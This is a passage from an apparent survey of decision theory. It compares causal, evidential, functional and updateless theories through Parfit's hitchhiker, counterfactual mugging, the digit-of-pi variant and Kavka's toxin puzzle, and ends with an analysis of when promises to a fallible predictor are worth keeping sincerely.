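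Meacham replies that this amounts to saying Eve would have been fine in a different situation. It would be a good excuse if every decision theory led to the same disaster, but Eve avoids the disaster if she follows a theory that requires her to do what she would have bound herself to do.

A better defence is the causal theorist's usual one, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Parfit supports it with an example in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He begs the robber to go ahead, and threats no longer work on him. It was rational for him to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

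This case differs somewhat from the hitchhiker's. The drug helps because the robber can see that threats have become pointless. Some of the mad things it might make the man do, such as hurting himself, would be unwanted side effects, and a supporter of UDT can agree that those acts are irrational. But paying the driver is the act the hitchhiker had to be disposed to perform in order to be rescued.

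Another of Parfit's examples removes this difference. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and comes to believe that ignoring them is always rational. The master can see this, so the slave goes free. One day the master forgets and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, knowing the master will carry out the threat, and both die. Parfit thinks the former slave was rational to acquire the disposition and the belief, but irrational to refuse, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one.

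A supporter of UDT would say that the refusal was part of the policy that freed him, and that the small risk of such an accident was worth taking. This supporter judges the refusal by the man's prior, whereas Parfit judges it by its consequences from then on, and the dispute is over which standard to use. The argument from precommitment therefore does not refute CDT, although it shows how much CDT's followers lose when they cannot bind themselves.

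### Blindfolds and self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect learning something to make her worse off. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before the boxes appeared. If the predictor knew that she would choose without looking, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she one-boxes and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it.

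Arntzenius gives a less exotic-looking example, which Meacham retells. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whichever she hears, because that bet gains more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. If she covered her ears and bet on the Yankees every time, she could expect to gain $7.

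An evidential theorist can answer as Parfit would, that it is rational to put on a blindfold and also rational to take both boxes without one. That answer is harder to accept in the baseball case, where the predictor's information leads her to make bad bets on games that nobody has rigged. Neither example is a problem for CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so the blindfold is worth nothing to her, and she bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her.

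Yudkowsky and Soares also use the argument from self-endorsement against CDT. They expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use. However, a CDT agent who could rewrite her own mind would stop following CDT in future problems about predictors, but would still follow it where the prediction had already been made. They also ask whether a parent who accepted CDT would have to hide the textbooks from a beloved daughter, who would do better in life by following FDT.

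Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. Parfit explains why this need not be absurd. A true theory of rationality might recommend that everyone believe some other theory, if it would be better for everyone to believe it. As he puts it, "to be self-effacing is not to be self-defeating." Similarly, a parent might be glad that a daughter held a comforting false belief, but that would not make the belief true.

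Meacham thinks that self-endorsement is relevant to judging a decision theory but is not always a fair test. An alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should stay away from her local bar, and EDT recommends this. Yet by EDT's standards, the best rule for her would be to go to the bar and not drink. EDT fails to recommend itself here only because she expects to break that rule. Meacham therefore sets aside agents who expect to break their rule, change their values or lose information. EDT still fails the test with transparent boxes, and CDT fails it with Satan's apple. He takes this as some reason to look for another theory.

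### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Several philosophers had already proposed such theories. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating. If two people play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, a purely self-interested player may cooperate at first to keep the other cooperating, but will defect in the last round. A constrained maximiser will cooperate even then if she expects the other player to be one too.

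MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can get in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's examples target the second step. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) notes that a constrained maximiser gains through the opportunities her disposition brings her, not through her choices themselves. The hitchhiker fits this description well, since only people who would pay are offered the ride. UDT is broader than Gauthier's theory because it applies to the transparent boxes, where there is no agreement to keep, and to agents who never set out to acquire any disposition.

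McClennen proposed "resolute choice", in which a person adopts a plan and then carries it out because it is her plan. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay. In the city she prefers paying to walking away, although she would prefer to keep the $1,000 if she considered the outcomes apart from the plan. McClennen thinks it misleading to call her constrained, because she never acts against her current preferences among acts. This avoids the charge that she knowingly chooses an act she thinks worse, but it requires her to have made a plan. Someone who unexpectedly finds herself in front of two full boxes has no plan to carry out, whereas a UDT agent would leave the $1,000 even without one.

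Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", published a year after Dai's post, comes closest to UDT. An agent chooses a strategy *s*, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, so as to maximise

Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *ic*(*w* : *s*) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows *s*, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility she initially assigned to *w*. She then performs the act the strategy gives for her present situation. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory has two versions, which correspond closely to updateless EDT and updateless CDT. Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, this one requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

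The main difference from UDT is that the strategy is for one person. Dai's agent chooses the output of a program that may be running in several places, whereas Meacham's causal version gives an agent no reason to cooperate with her twin. In a footnote, Meacham sketches an extension that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and tells each to do their part. The extension assumes that everyone ought to start from the same set of probabilities.

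Even the basic theory must specify which initial probabilities to use. Those a person first had in life seem arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. UDT also needs a prior and faces the same question. Meacham admits that his theory has counterintuitive results too. Its evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 beside a full glass box. The theory also recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar even though she believes she will probably drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

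## Counterfactual mugging: how updateless decision theory chooses

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* poses a problem in which the agent who pays gets nothing in return, unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued, or the agent in Newcomb's problem who leaves the $1,000 and gets $1 million. Omega, a perfect predictor who never lies, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay after tails. She had never heard of this arrangement before, and she will never meet Omega again.

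Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, paying is the better policy as long as its predictions are right with probability above 50.5%.

But the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so CDT, EDT and updateful FDT all recommend refusing, just as they recommend taking both transparent boxes. Omega's prediction affects her winnings only if the coin lands heads, and since she has ruled that out, paying would only lose her $100.

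CDT and EDT agents would both have agreed to pay if asked early enough, but they differ on how early that is. LessWrong's reference page on UDT supposes that Omega scans the agent's brain and later uses the scan to simulate her. Before the scan, a CDT agent will commit to paying because her commitment will affect the simulation. After the scan she will not, even if she doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will commit at any time before she learns the result, as long as she thinks her choice is evidence of what the simulation does.

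People's intuitions about the case depend on how it is described. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. However, repeated offers give even a CDT agent a reason to pay if Omega bases later predictions on what she does now. Nesov made the offer unique to exclude that reason.

One reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar case. A company is selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you give Bob his $100 back? Some readers thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship to protect and may want favours from Bob in future, and neither of these reasons for paying applies to Omega.

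### The algorithm

Dai used counterfactual mugging as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a computer program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and has to return an output Y. Its choice determines what S returns on X wherever that computation takes place. If Omega runs S on X, it also gets Y, as does anyone who runs a differently written but logically equivalent program on X.

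Dai treats the universe as a program that contains S. Since the agent does not know which program the universe is, its designer has to supply:

- a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which is a way the universe might be
- a utility function U, which assigns a value to each combination E of histories that these programs might have when they run
- a "mathematical intuition" M, which estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned a given output

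McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the rule formally. On receiving X, the agent returns the output Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all combinations of histories E. If the agent's preferences about one world-program do not depend on what happens in another, it can represent them with a probability for each program and a utility for each history. Those probabilities are its prior. It never revises them in the light of X, which it uses only to find the places where its output makes a difference.

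In the mugging, there are two world-programs with a probability of 0.5 each, and the agent starts with $100. In the tails program, Omega asks S for money. In the heads program, Omega works out what S would return on the input "tails" and pays out if the answer is "pay". (Dai's own version has heads and tails the other way round.)

| Output on the input "tails" | Final balance after tails | Final balance after heads | Average |
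|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So the agent pays when its input is "tails". The heads program also depends on how the agent responds to that input, so the agent has to consider the outcomes in both columns.

Dai presented the algorithm as a sketch with important parts missing. The mathematical intuition has to handle logical counterfactuals, as FDT does, and Dai assumed that the agent had some way to do this.

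### Two copies that must choose differently

In 2010 Dai found a mistake in this first version, now known as UDT1. Suppose Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

When copy 1 considers returning A, it has to work out what copy 2 would then do. If it concludes that copy 2 would also return A, then by symmetry returning B would lead copy 2 to return B, and both options are worth nothing. If it concludes that copy 2 would do the opposite, both options are worth $10 and it may as well pick A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and may as well pick A too, so both return A and get nothing.

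UDT1 would succeed if the mathematical intuition happened to associate success with A for copy 1 and with B for copy 2, but nothing in the algorithm guarantees this. Dai's repair, UDT1.1, makes the agent choose a complete policy before it looks at its input. There are four policies here:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
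| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Policies 3 and 4 are equally good. Both copies run the same search and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy, say policy 3. Copy 1 then looks up its number and returns A, and copy 2 returns B. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy *f* that maximises Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), then returns *f*(X). It could do the whole calculation before observing anything.

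The same mistake can cost a single agent money. In an example on LessWrong's reference page, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen a different amount had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent that believes it would have taken $10 after heads will take $10 after tails, because choosing $20 would get it nothing. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

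Dai's repair relies on the two copies having the same program and goals. Agents that differ in both cannot be sure of finding the same policy, and Dai suspected that reasoning about logical correlations would not be enough for them to reach a fair outcome.

### What UDT is optimal at

In a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski claims that a UDT agent gets the highest expected utility by its own prior. The claim is clearest for problems that one can draw as a tree, where chance makes some of the moves and a single agent makes all the others. Once the agent's policy is fixed, every branch has a definite probability. UDT picks the policy with the highest average utility over the whole tree, even if that policy is not subgame perfect.

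This is true almost by definition, and Demski does not extend it to problems with several agents or to uncertainty about mathematics. A critic can accept it and still ask why anyone should care about expected utility calculated from the prior.

MacAskill illustrates this objection with an example about sandwiches. An agent thinks she prefers avocado to hummus, then tastes both and discovers that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by her prior, but that she should obviously eat the hummus.

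Demski replies that she would also eat the hummus under UDT. Suppose she was initially 70% confident that she preferred avocado, and that eating the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. By her prior, always choosing avocado is worth 0.7, always choosing hummus is worth 0.3, and choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 1. The last policy is the best, and under it she eats hummus once she finds out that she prefers it.

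An updateless agent can therefore learn from experience. To value a policy, she multiplies the probability of each possible observation by her average utility if she makes it, then adds the results. If her act after one observation doesn't affect her utility after any other, she can choose the best act for each observation separately, and she gets the same answer as if she had updated. In Dai's example, an agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy by the prior is to say 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayesian updating requires. The mugging is different because the agent's winnings after heads depend on what she would do after tails.

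### Which prior counts

MacAskill's objection is wrong about what UDT recommends, but he is right that much depends on the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 post, asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. The agent learns about the coin and how it landed at the same time, so she may never have believed that it was equally likely to land either way. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski points out that people who apply UDT to the mugging have to construct a suitable prior from the story, and argues that this step deserves much more study.

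One of Nesov's readers showed that a different prior can easily change the answer. In the reader's example, another predictor, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so the agent should refuse if *p* is above about 33%.

A UDT agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that she has met Omega instead, because that would mean updating on whom she met. She has to argue that No-mega was unlikely to begin with, or that another imaginary predictor, who rewards people for paying, was just as likely and cancels No-mega out. Both arguments are reasonable for No-mega, who was invented to raise this problem, but they require her to have sensible opinions about every such predictor before she has seen any evidence.

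Demski thinks this is a serious difficulty. An agent learning about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to strange possibilities. Suppose its prior gives a probability of one in a million to a world run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. A reward worth about $5 billion is then enough to make a UDT agent refuse Omega, and no amount of evidence that it lives on Earth will change this. UDT is supposed to give the right answer in the mugging, but an agent with a realistic prior might never act as if it were in that problem.

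Demski also describes a never-ending mugging in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. The prior has not changed, so an agent who was right to pay in the first week is right to pay in the hundredth, by which time she has lost $10,000. Demski expects many people who would happily pay once to begin to feel foolish.

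One remedy is to require that the agent eventually update on everything it learns, but slowly enough that it still pays in ordinary muggings. It would then pay Omega for a while and stop. An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay objects that an agent who expected to update this way would want to modify itself to avoid it. Demski answers that nobody has proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves too, and that an agent with a broad prior might see that its prior was poor and do so.

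Demski's better argument concerns an AI that is supposed to use its designers' prior. The designers have narrowed this prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be a disaster. They would surely want the AI to find out which is right and use it, even if UDT with a 50–50 mixture of the two recommended something else. People are in a similar position because they do not know exactly what their own priors are or ought to be. This is a good reason not to treat one's first guess at a prior as final, but it does not show which discoveries should change an agent's prior and which, like the result of Omega's coin flip, she should set aside. One of the developers of "open-minded updatelessness" suggests in a comment on the essay that she should revise her prior when she thinks of a possibility she had overlooked or changes her mind about how to choose priors.

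Another idea is to treat the prior as the result of a bargain between versions of the agent in different possible branches. The version that sees tails might agree to lose $100 for the sake of the version that sees heads, but not to keep losing $100 forever. Demski admits that this is vague. In a single mugging, the heads version has nothing to offer in return, so it is unclear why the tails version would agree to anything.

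### A coin made of mathematics

Nesov's sequel, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would have handed over $100 for an even one. Someone who doesn't know the digit should think it equally likely to be odd or even, so, as with the coin, a policy of paying seems to have an expected value of $4,950. Nesov wanted to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed the other way but a digit of pi could not have been different.

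To decide whether to pay out when a digit of pi is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. Nesov suggests that Omega could find the part of the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, replace its answer with "even", and run the altered program. One reader objected that the question has no objective answer, because the answer depends on how Omega makes the change, and asked what the agent would do if the number 1 were even. Nesov replied that a program's knowledge of one digit of pi is fairly easy to isolate, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything the program does.

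Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if somebody *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, but an agent who checked the digit herself would discover that the message was false. Dai suggested a different interpretation, in which Omega runs altered copies of the agent. An agent who calculates that the digit is even then cannot be sure that nobody has altered her, so she should act as if she did not know the answer, and pay.

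Without such an argument, it is unclear what UDT recommends. Its prior covers different world-programs, but mathematics is the same in all of them. If the agent's mathematical intuition is good enough to work out the digit, it assigns probability zero to the digit being odd. Paying is then worth −$100, so she refuses. To pay, she would have to be updateless about mathematics too, and keep using the probability she gave to "the digit is odd" before she worked out the digit.

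*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes a designer who does not know the millionth digit of pi and would want an AI to accept a bet on it and pay if it loses. The AI may later find the digit so easy to calculate that being asked to pay because it is even seems like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI refuses, its designer was wrong to expect it to keep the bargain, but to pay, it has to keep a "logical prior" however much mathematics it learns.

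Whether the agent should pay depends on how much mathematics this prior should already contain. With Nesov's sums, she should pay if the prior gives the digit more than about a 1% chance of being odd. A prior that includes the first 10,000 digits of pi gives it no chance of being odd, and one that includes only basic arithmetic gives it about a 50% chance. But basic arithmetic already implies what the digit is, so the second prior has to leave out some of what follows from it. One commenter on the 2012 post argued that there must be a limit to how much the prior can leave out, because if the "coin" were as simple as whether 1 equals 1, not even a CDT agent would have agreed to the bet in advance.

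Another proposal from the same discussion uses the length of proofs. If the digit is really odd, both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are logically true, because their shared condition is false. Omega could believe whichever statement has the shorter proof. This works when the digit is hard to calculate and the agent is simple. When the digit is easy to calculate, both statements may have short proofs that ignore how the agent makes decisions, so Omega might not pay an agent who would have paid if the digit had been even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes another attempt, which scores mathematical theories by how many simple consistency tests they pass. That approach also had trouble determining what the agent would do if the digit were different.

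How Omega picked the digit also matters. If Omega looks up pi first and makes the offer only when the digit is even, anyone with a policy of paying is giving money away. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega is not trying to win. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* says the agent should have a prior over Omega's methods. If Omega chose the position of the digit at random, the agent can be updateless about that position, and the problem is no harder than the coin version. The difficulty remains when the digit could not have been different, and one commenter in the 2012 discussion concluded that the agent should then refuse. On this view, seeing how a coin landed tells the agent where she is among the possible worlds, but learning a mathematical fact changes which worlds she should consider possible.

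### Whether the other branch matters

Even with an ordinary coin, the simplest reason to refuse is that the coin did not land heads. Someone might hope that physics creates many worlds, and that in half of them another version of the agent is collecting $10,000. Nesov rules this out in a postscript by supposing that the coin was deterministic and landed tails in practically all worlds, so practically no version of the agent gets the money.

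Readers who would pay often argued from regret. Suppose the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you are not someone who would have paid." The agent would wish that she were. Since she did not know how the coin would land, she should have wanted to be someone who pays, and so she should pay now that it has landed tails. Parfit denies this last step because he thinks it can be rational to have a disposition but irrational to act on it.

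The argument from riches is also weaker here than in the earlier cases. If a thousand people meet Omega and each has a separate coin, those who would pay end up $4,950 richer on average. But if one coin decides for all of them and it lands tails, everyone who pays loses $100 and nobody gains. A supporter of UDT must then say that payers do better in expectation under the prior, even though every refuser ends up richer than every payer.

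A second complaint is that the agent should not use probabilities from before the toss when she now has better ones. A UDT agent knows that the coin landed tails. If Omega offered her a separate bet on how it had landed, she would bet on tails, for the same reason that she eats the hummus. She still pays Omega because she assesses her policy by its results in both cases, heads and tails. The complaint therefore does not show that she has made a factual mistake, but it does raise the question of why she should care about a case that she knows is not actual.

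A symmetrical version, sometimes called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, gives the agent a more selfish reason to pay. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on either result is certain to gain $9,900, while one who would refuse on either is certain to gain nothing. Caring about the other branch therefore earns her money in the actual world. But she may not need to care about it to pay. If she knows that she would make the same choice on either result, paying now is evidence that she would have paid on the other, and an EDT agent would pay for that reason. This reasoning doesn't help in Nesov's version, where an agent who pays never gets her money back.

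The agent might also wonder whether she is Omega's simulation, as Neal suggests for very accurate predictors in Newcomb's problem. If the coin landed heads, Omega has to simulate her being told that it landed tails. If the simulation is conscious, she cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. At even odds, paying gets the real person $10,000 half the time and costs $100 half the time, so a CDT or EDT agent who cares about the real person should pay. This gives the same expected gain of $4,950 without updatelessness, but only because she is no longer certain that the coin landed tails, so the argument does not apply to an agent who knows that she is real.

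### Dai's doubts and "commitment theory"

Dai later became much less confident about the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai suggests that MIRI was mistaken to present FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more philosophers by presenting this work as a source of new puzzles. Dai was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track", and had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

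Some of the doubts concern selfishness. Most people would rather get $100 themselves than have it go to an exact copy. A UDT agent's utility function is defined over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". This avoids conflicts between an agent and her copies, but only by assuming that she lacks the selfish preferences humans seem to have. Humans also can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other processes will decide as they do.

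Another puzzle on Dai's list is a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, who are paired at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of agent they face. Suppose 90% follow UDT and the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma. The UDT agents do best to cooperate, since they mostly meet one another, and they average $900,000. If they defected, they would get only $1,000 each. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. Anyone who judges decision theories by how rich their followers are has to explain why the CDT agents earn more.

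*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Elias Schmied, July 2026) is a reformulation that tries to keep UDT's recommendations without its claims about rationality. Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to her past self, and she can still agree with the causal theorist that paying is irrational. Decision theory can go on studying which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" studies what the great commitment covers.

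This is close to McClennen's resolute choice, but the commitment is general, so it can cover offers the agent never foresaw. Schmied thinks it also handles Nesov's deterministic coin better than MacAskill's proposal, which uses CDT to assess people's dispositions as well as their acts. Once someone knows the coin was always going to land tails, CDT gives her no reason to value a disposition to pay, but a commitment she made earlier still applies.

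The proposal makes UDT easier to accept, but the hard questions about priors remain, because the agent still has to decide what her past self would have agreed to and how much that self knew. If she never made the commitment, UDT still implies that she should pay, whereas Schmied can only advise her to commit before the next offer.

Some readers disliked the concession about rationality. One thought it was too early to give up the word "rational" because a more elegant account of it might still be found. Another thought Newcomb-like problems show that the best algorithm to have does not always produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules may sometimes forbid the best act. Despite having proposed the new framing, Schmied disagreed with the second reader and thinks supporters of UDT and FDT are right to call the act itself correct.

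## The toxin puzzle and the truthful letter: deceiving a predictor and being manipulated by one

Parfit's hitchhiker would do best if the driver believed she would pay and she then kept the $1,000. Supporters of FDT and UDT usually set this possibility aside by assuming the predictor is very accurate. But people can often fool one another, so it matters whether these theories tell an agent to be honest or only to avoid getting caught.

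### Intending to drink a toxin

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. Once she has been paid, she may change her mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money.

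She would gladly be ill for a day to get a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She could plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, but someone with that plan does not really intend to drink. The contract forbids her from giving herself a reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, and from hiring a hypnotist to plant the intention.

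Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or would at least find it extremely difficult. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her an excellent reason to *have* the intention but no reason to drink. He compares this to belief, since people also cannot believe whatever they would like to.

A CDT agent is in this position. Tomorrow she will compare the effects of drinking and not drinking, and she won't drink. She can work this out tonight, so the scanner finds no intention to drink. An EDT agent won't drink either, because she will have checked her bank balance by the afternoon and drinking will tell her nothing new about the money.

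An FDT or UDT agent drinks the toxin. If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, a policy of drinking after she has been paid is worth $999,000, while not drinking is worth nothing. She knows tonight that she will drink tomorrow, so she has no trouble intending to.

This calculation assumes that what she intends at midnight depends on what she would do in the afternoon. If she could sincerely intend to drink and then change her mind for some reason she hadn't foreseen, she would get the money without the illness. But an agent who understands her own reasoning cannot count on such a change of mind. With these stakes, a policy of drinking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of payment by just 0.1 percentage points.

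Pittard's *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle* describes a version with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the billionaire offers the agent the toxin and no money. If it lands tails, he gives her a million dollars, provided she would have drunk the toxin after heads. This is counterfactual mugging with a minute of nausea in place of the $100. A UDT agent who sees heads therefore drinks the toxin and gets nothing for it. Pittard points out that, by Kavka's reasoning, a rational agent could not do this.

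### Gauthier and Bratman on whether to drink

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that drinking the toxin is rational. He begins with a story, adapted from David Hume, about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later, and both would gain by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once she has received help, she will gain nothing by returning it. If she always does whatever has the best consequences from then on, her neighbour can foresee that she won't return the help, and both will harvest alone.

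Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it creates. A way of deliberating that lets the farmer sincerely promise to help is therefore rational, and so is the help she later gives.

He thinks people should keep a promise if and only if keeping it will leave them better off than if they had made no promise at all. If you offer $100 for something worth at least that much to you, and later realise that the seller would have taken $50, you should still pay the $100, because you are better off than if you had made no offer. But if you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise.

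Drinking the toxin passes the test, since being rich and briefly ill is better than being neither. Gauthier adds that most people would think it worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if this would satisfy the billionaire. Deciding to drink gets the same money with less trouble.

UDT goes further than this test, which Gauthier offers as a first approximation. Someone who promised Omega $100 before the coin toss and then saw tails would be worse off paying than if she had never promised. Gauthier's test would release her, but UDT would still require her to pay.

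Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) starts from the reasons people make plans. They have limited time to think and need to be able to predict what they will do, and plans would help with neither if people reconsidered everything from scratch at each moment. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects two simpler views. Bratman finds "resolution", the view that one should carry out one's plan, too rigid. He thinks "sophistication", the view that one should follow one's current ranking of the options, cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan when tempted to drop it.

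Bratman's alternative depends on later regret. Rudy-Hiller (2019) summarises it in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*. A person may form an intention for the benefits of the intention itself, but only if she expects that it will be rational to carry it out and does not expect to regret having stuck to it. Someone who resolves to stop after one glass of wine will probably be glad tomorrow that she did, but someone who drinks the toxin will look back on a day of pain that gained her nothing. She should therefore not drink, and if she knows this, she cannot rationally intend to. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this solution particularly compelling.

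A supporter of UDT would reply that regret depends on what one imagines changing. The agent may wish she could have skipped the illness, but she will not wish she were someone who would have skipped it, because that person would not have got the million. Bratman's test treats the money as settled, which is the point in dispute. The test also seems to imply that the hitchhiker should keep the $1,000, which many people find harder to accept than leaving the toxin alone.

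Rudy-Hiller and the philosopher Alfred Mele disagree about what stops an ordinary person from forming the intention. Rudy-Hiller discusses Mele's character Ted, who is cursed to drink every vial of toxin he comes across and can choose only whether to do so intentionally. Ted can intend to drink, and so win the million, although he has no good reason to drink. Mele infers that other people can't form the intention because they believe they will not even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks it is because they believe they will have no motive that could explain their drinking. A UDT agent faces neither obstacle, because she expects to drink and knows what her motive will be. She can therefore win the prize, though Bratman could still say that she is irrational to drink.

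### When an insincere promise pays

Kavka's scanner is never wrong. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces it with a fallible lie detector. Wapner reports current estimates that real lie detectors recognise both true and false statements about 70% to 80% of the time.

The hitchhiker's problem shows how accurate a predictor must be for honesty to be worthwhile. Let *V* be the value of being rescued, *c* the price of the ride, and *p* the probability that the driver correctly judges whether the hitchhiker would pay. Being left in the desert has a value of zero.

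- If she would pay, the driver takes her with probability *p*, so her promise is worth *p*(*V* − *c*).
- If she would not pay, the driver takes her only by mistake, so her promise is worth (1 − *p*)*V*.

Sincerity is better when *p*(*V* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to

*p* > *V* / (2*V* − *c*)

With *V* = $1,000,000 and *c* = $1,000, the threshold is about 50.025%, so an FDT or UDT agent would keep her word even if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than chance. At exactly 50%, an insincere promise is worth $500 more than a sincere one.

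The threshold rises with the price. If the driver wanted $500,000, she would have to judge correctly more than two-thirds of the time, and if she wanted $900,000, about 91% of the time. With a lie detector that was right 70% of the time, sincerity would be worthwhile only for prices up to about $571,000.

The kind of mistakes the driver makes also matters. The formula assumes that she is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, but some people are trusting. If she believes every honest promise, lying is the better choice when she would also believe more than 99.9% of lies. An FDT agent who met such a driver, or who was an exceptionally good liar, should promise to pay and then not pay.

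FDT and UDT therefore favour honesty only where other people can tell well enough whether the agent would lie. Neither theory has a general rule against lying, which is an act with good or bad results like any other. An agent may care about honesty for its own sake, but a CDT agent with the same preference would be honest too.

Gauthier accepts a similar limit. He assumes the farmer is a poor deceiver and her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, and he acknowledges insincere assurances sometimes work better. In *Morals by Agreement* he had called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Cooperation benefits his constrained maximisers only if they recognise one another often enough and cheats fool them rarely enough. The hitchhiker's threshold is a simpler condition of the same kind, since only the driver has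 to judge anyone.

### A letter that contains only the truth

A predictor can also take advantage of an agent, and can do so without lying. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with XOR blackmail, a problem that Soares and a colleague, Fallenstein, published in 2015. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

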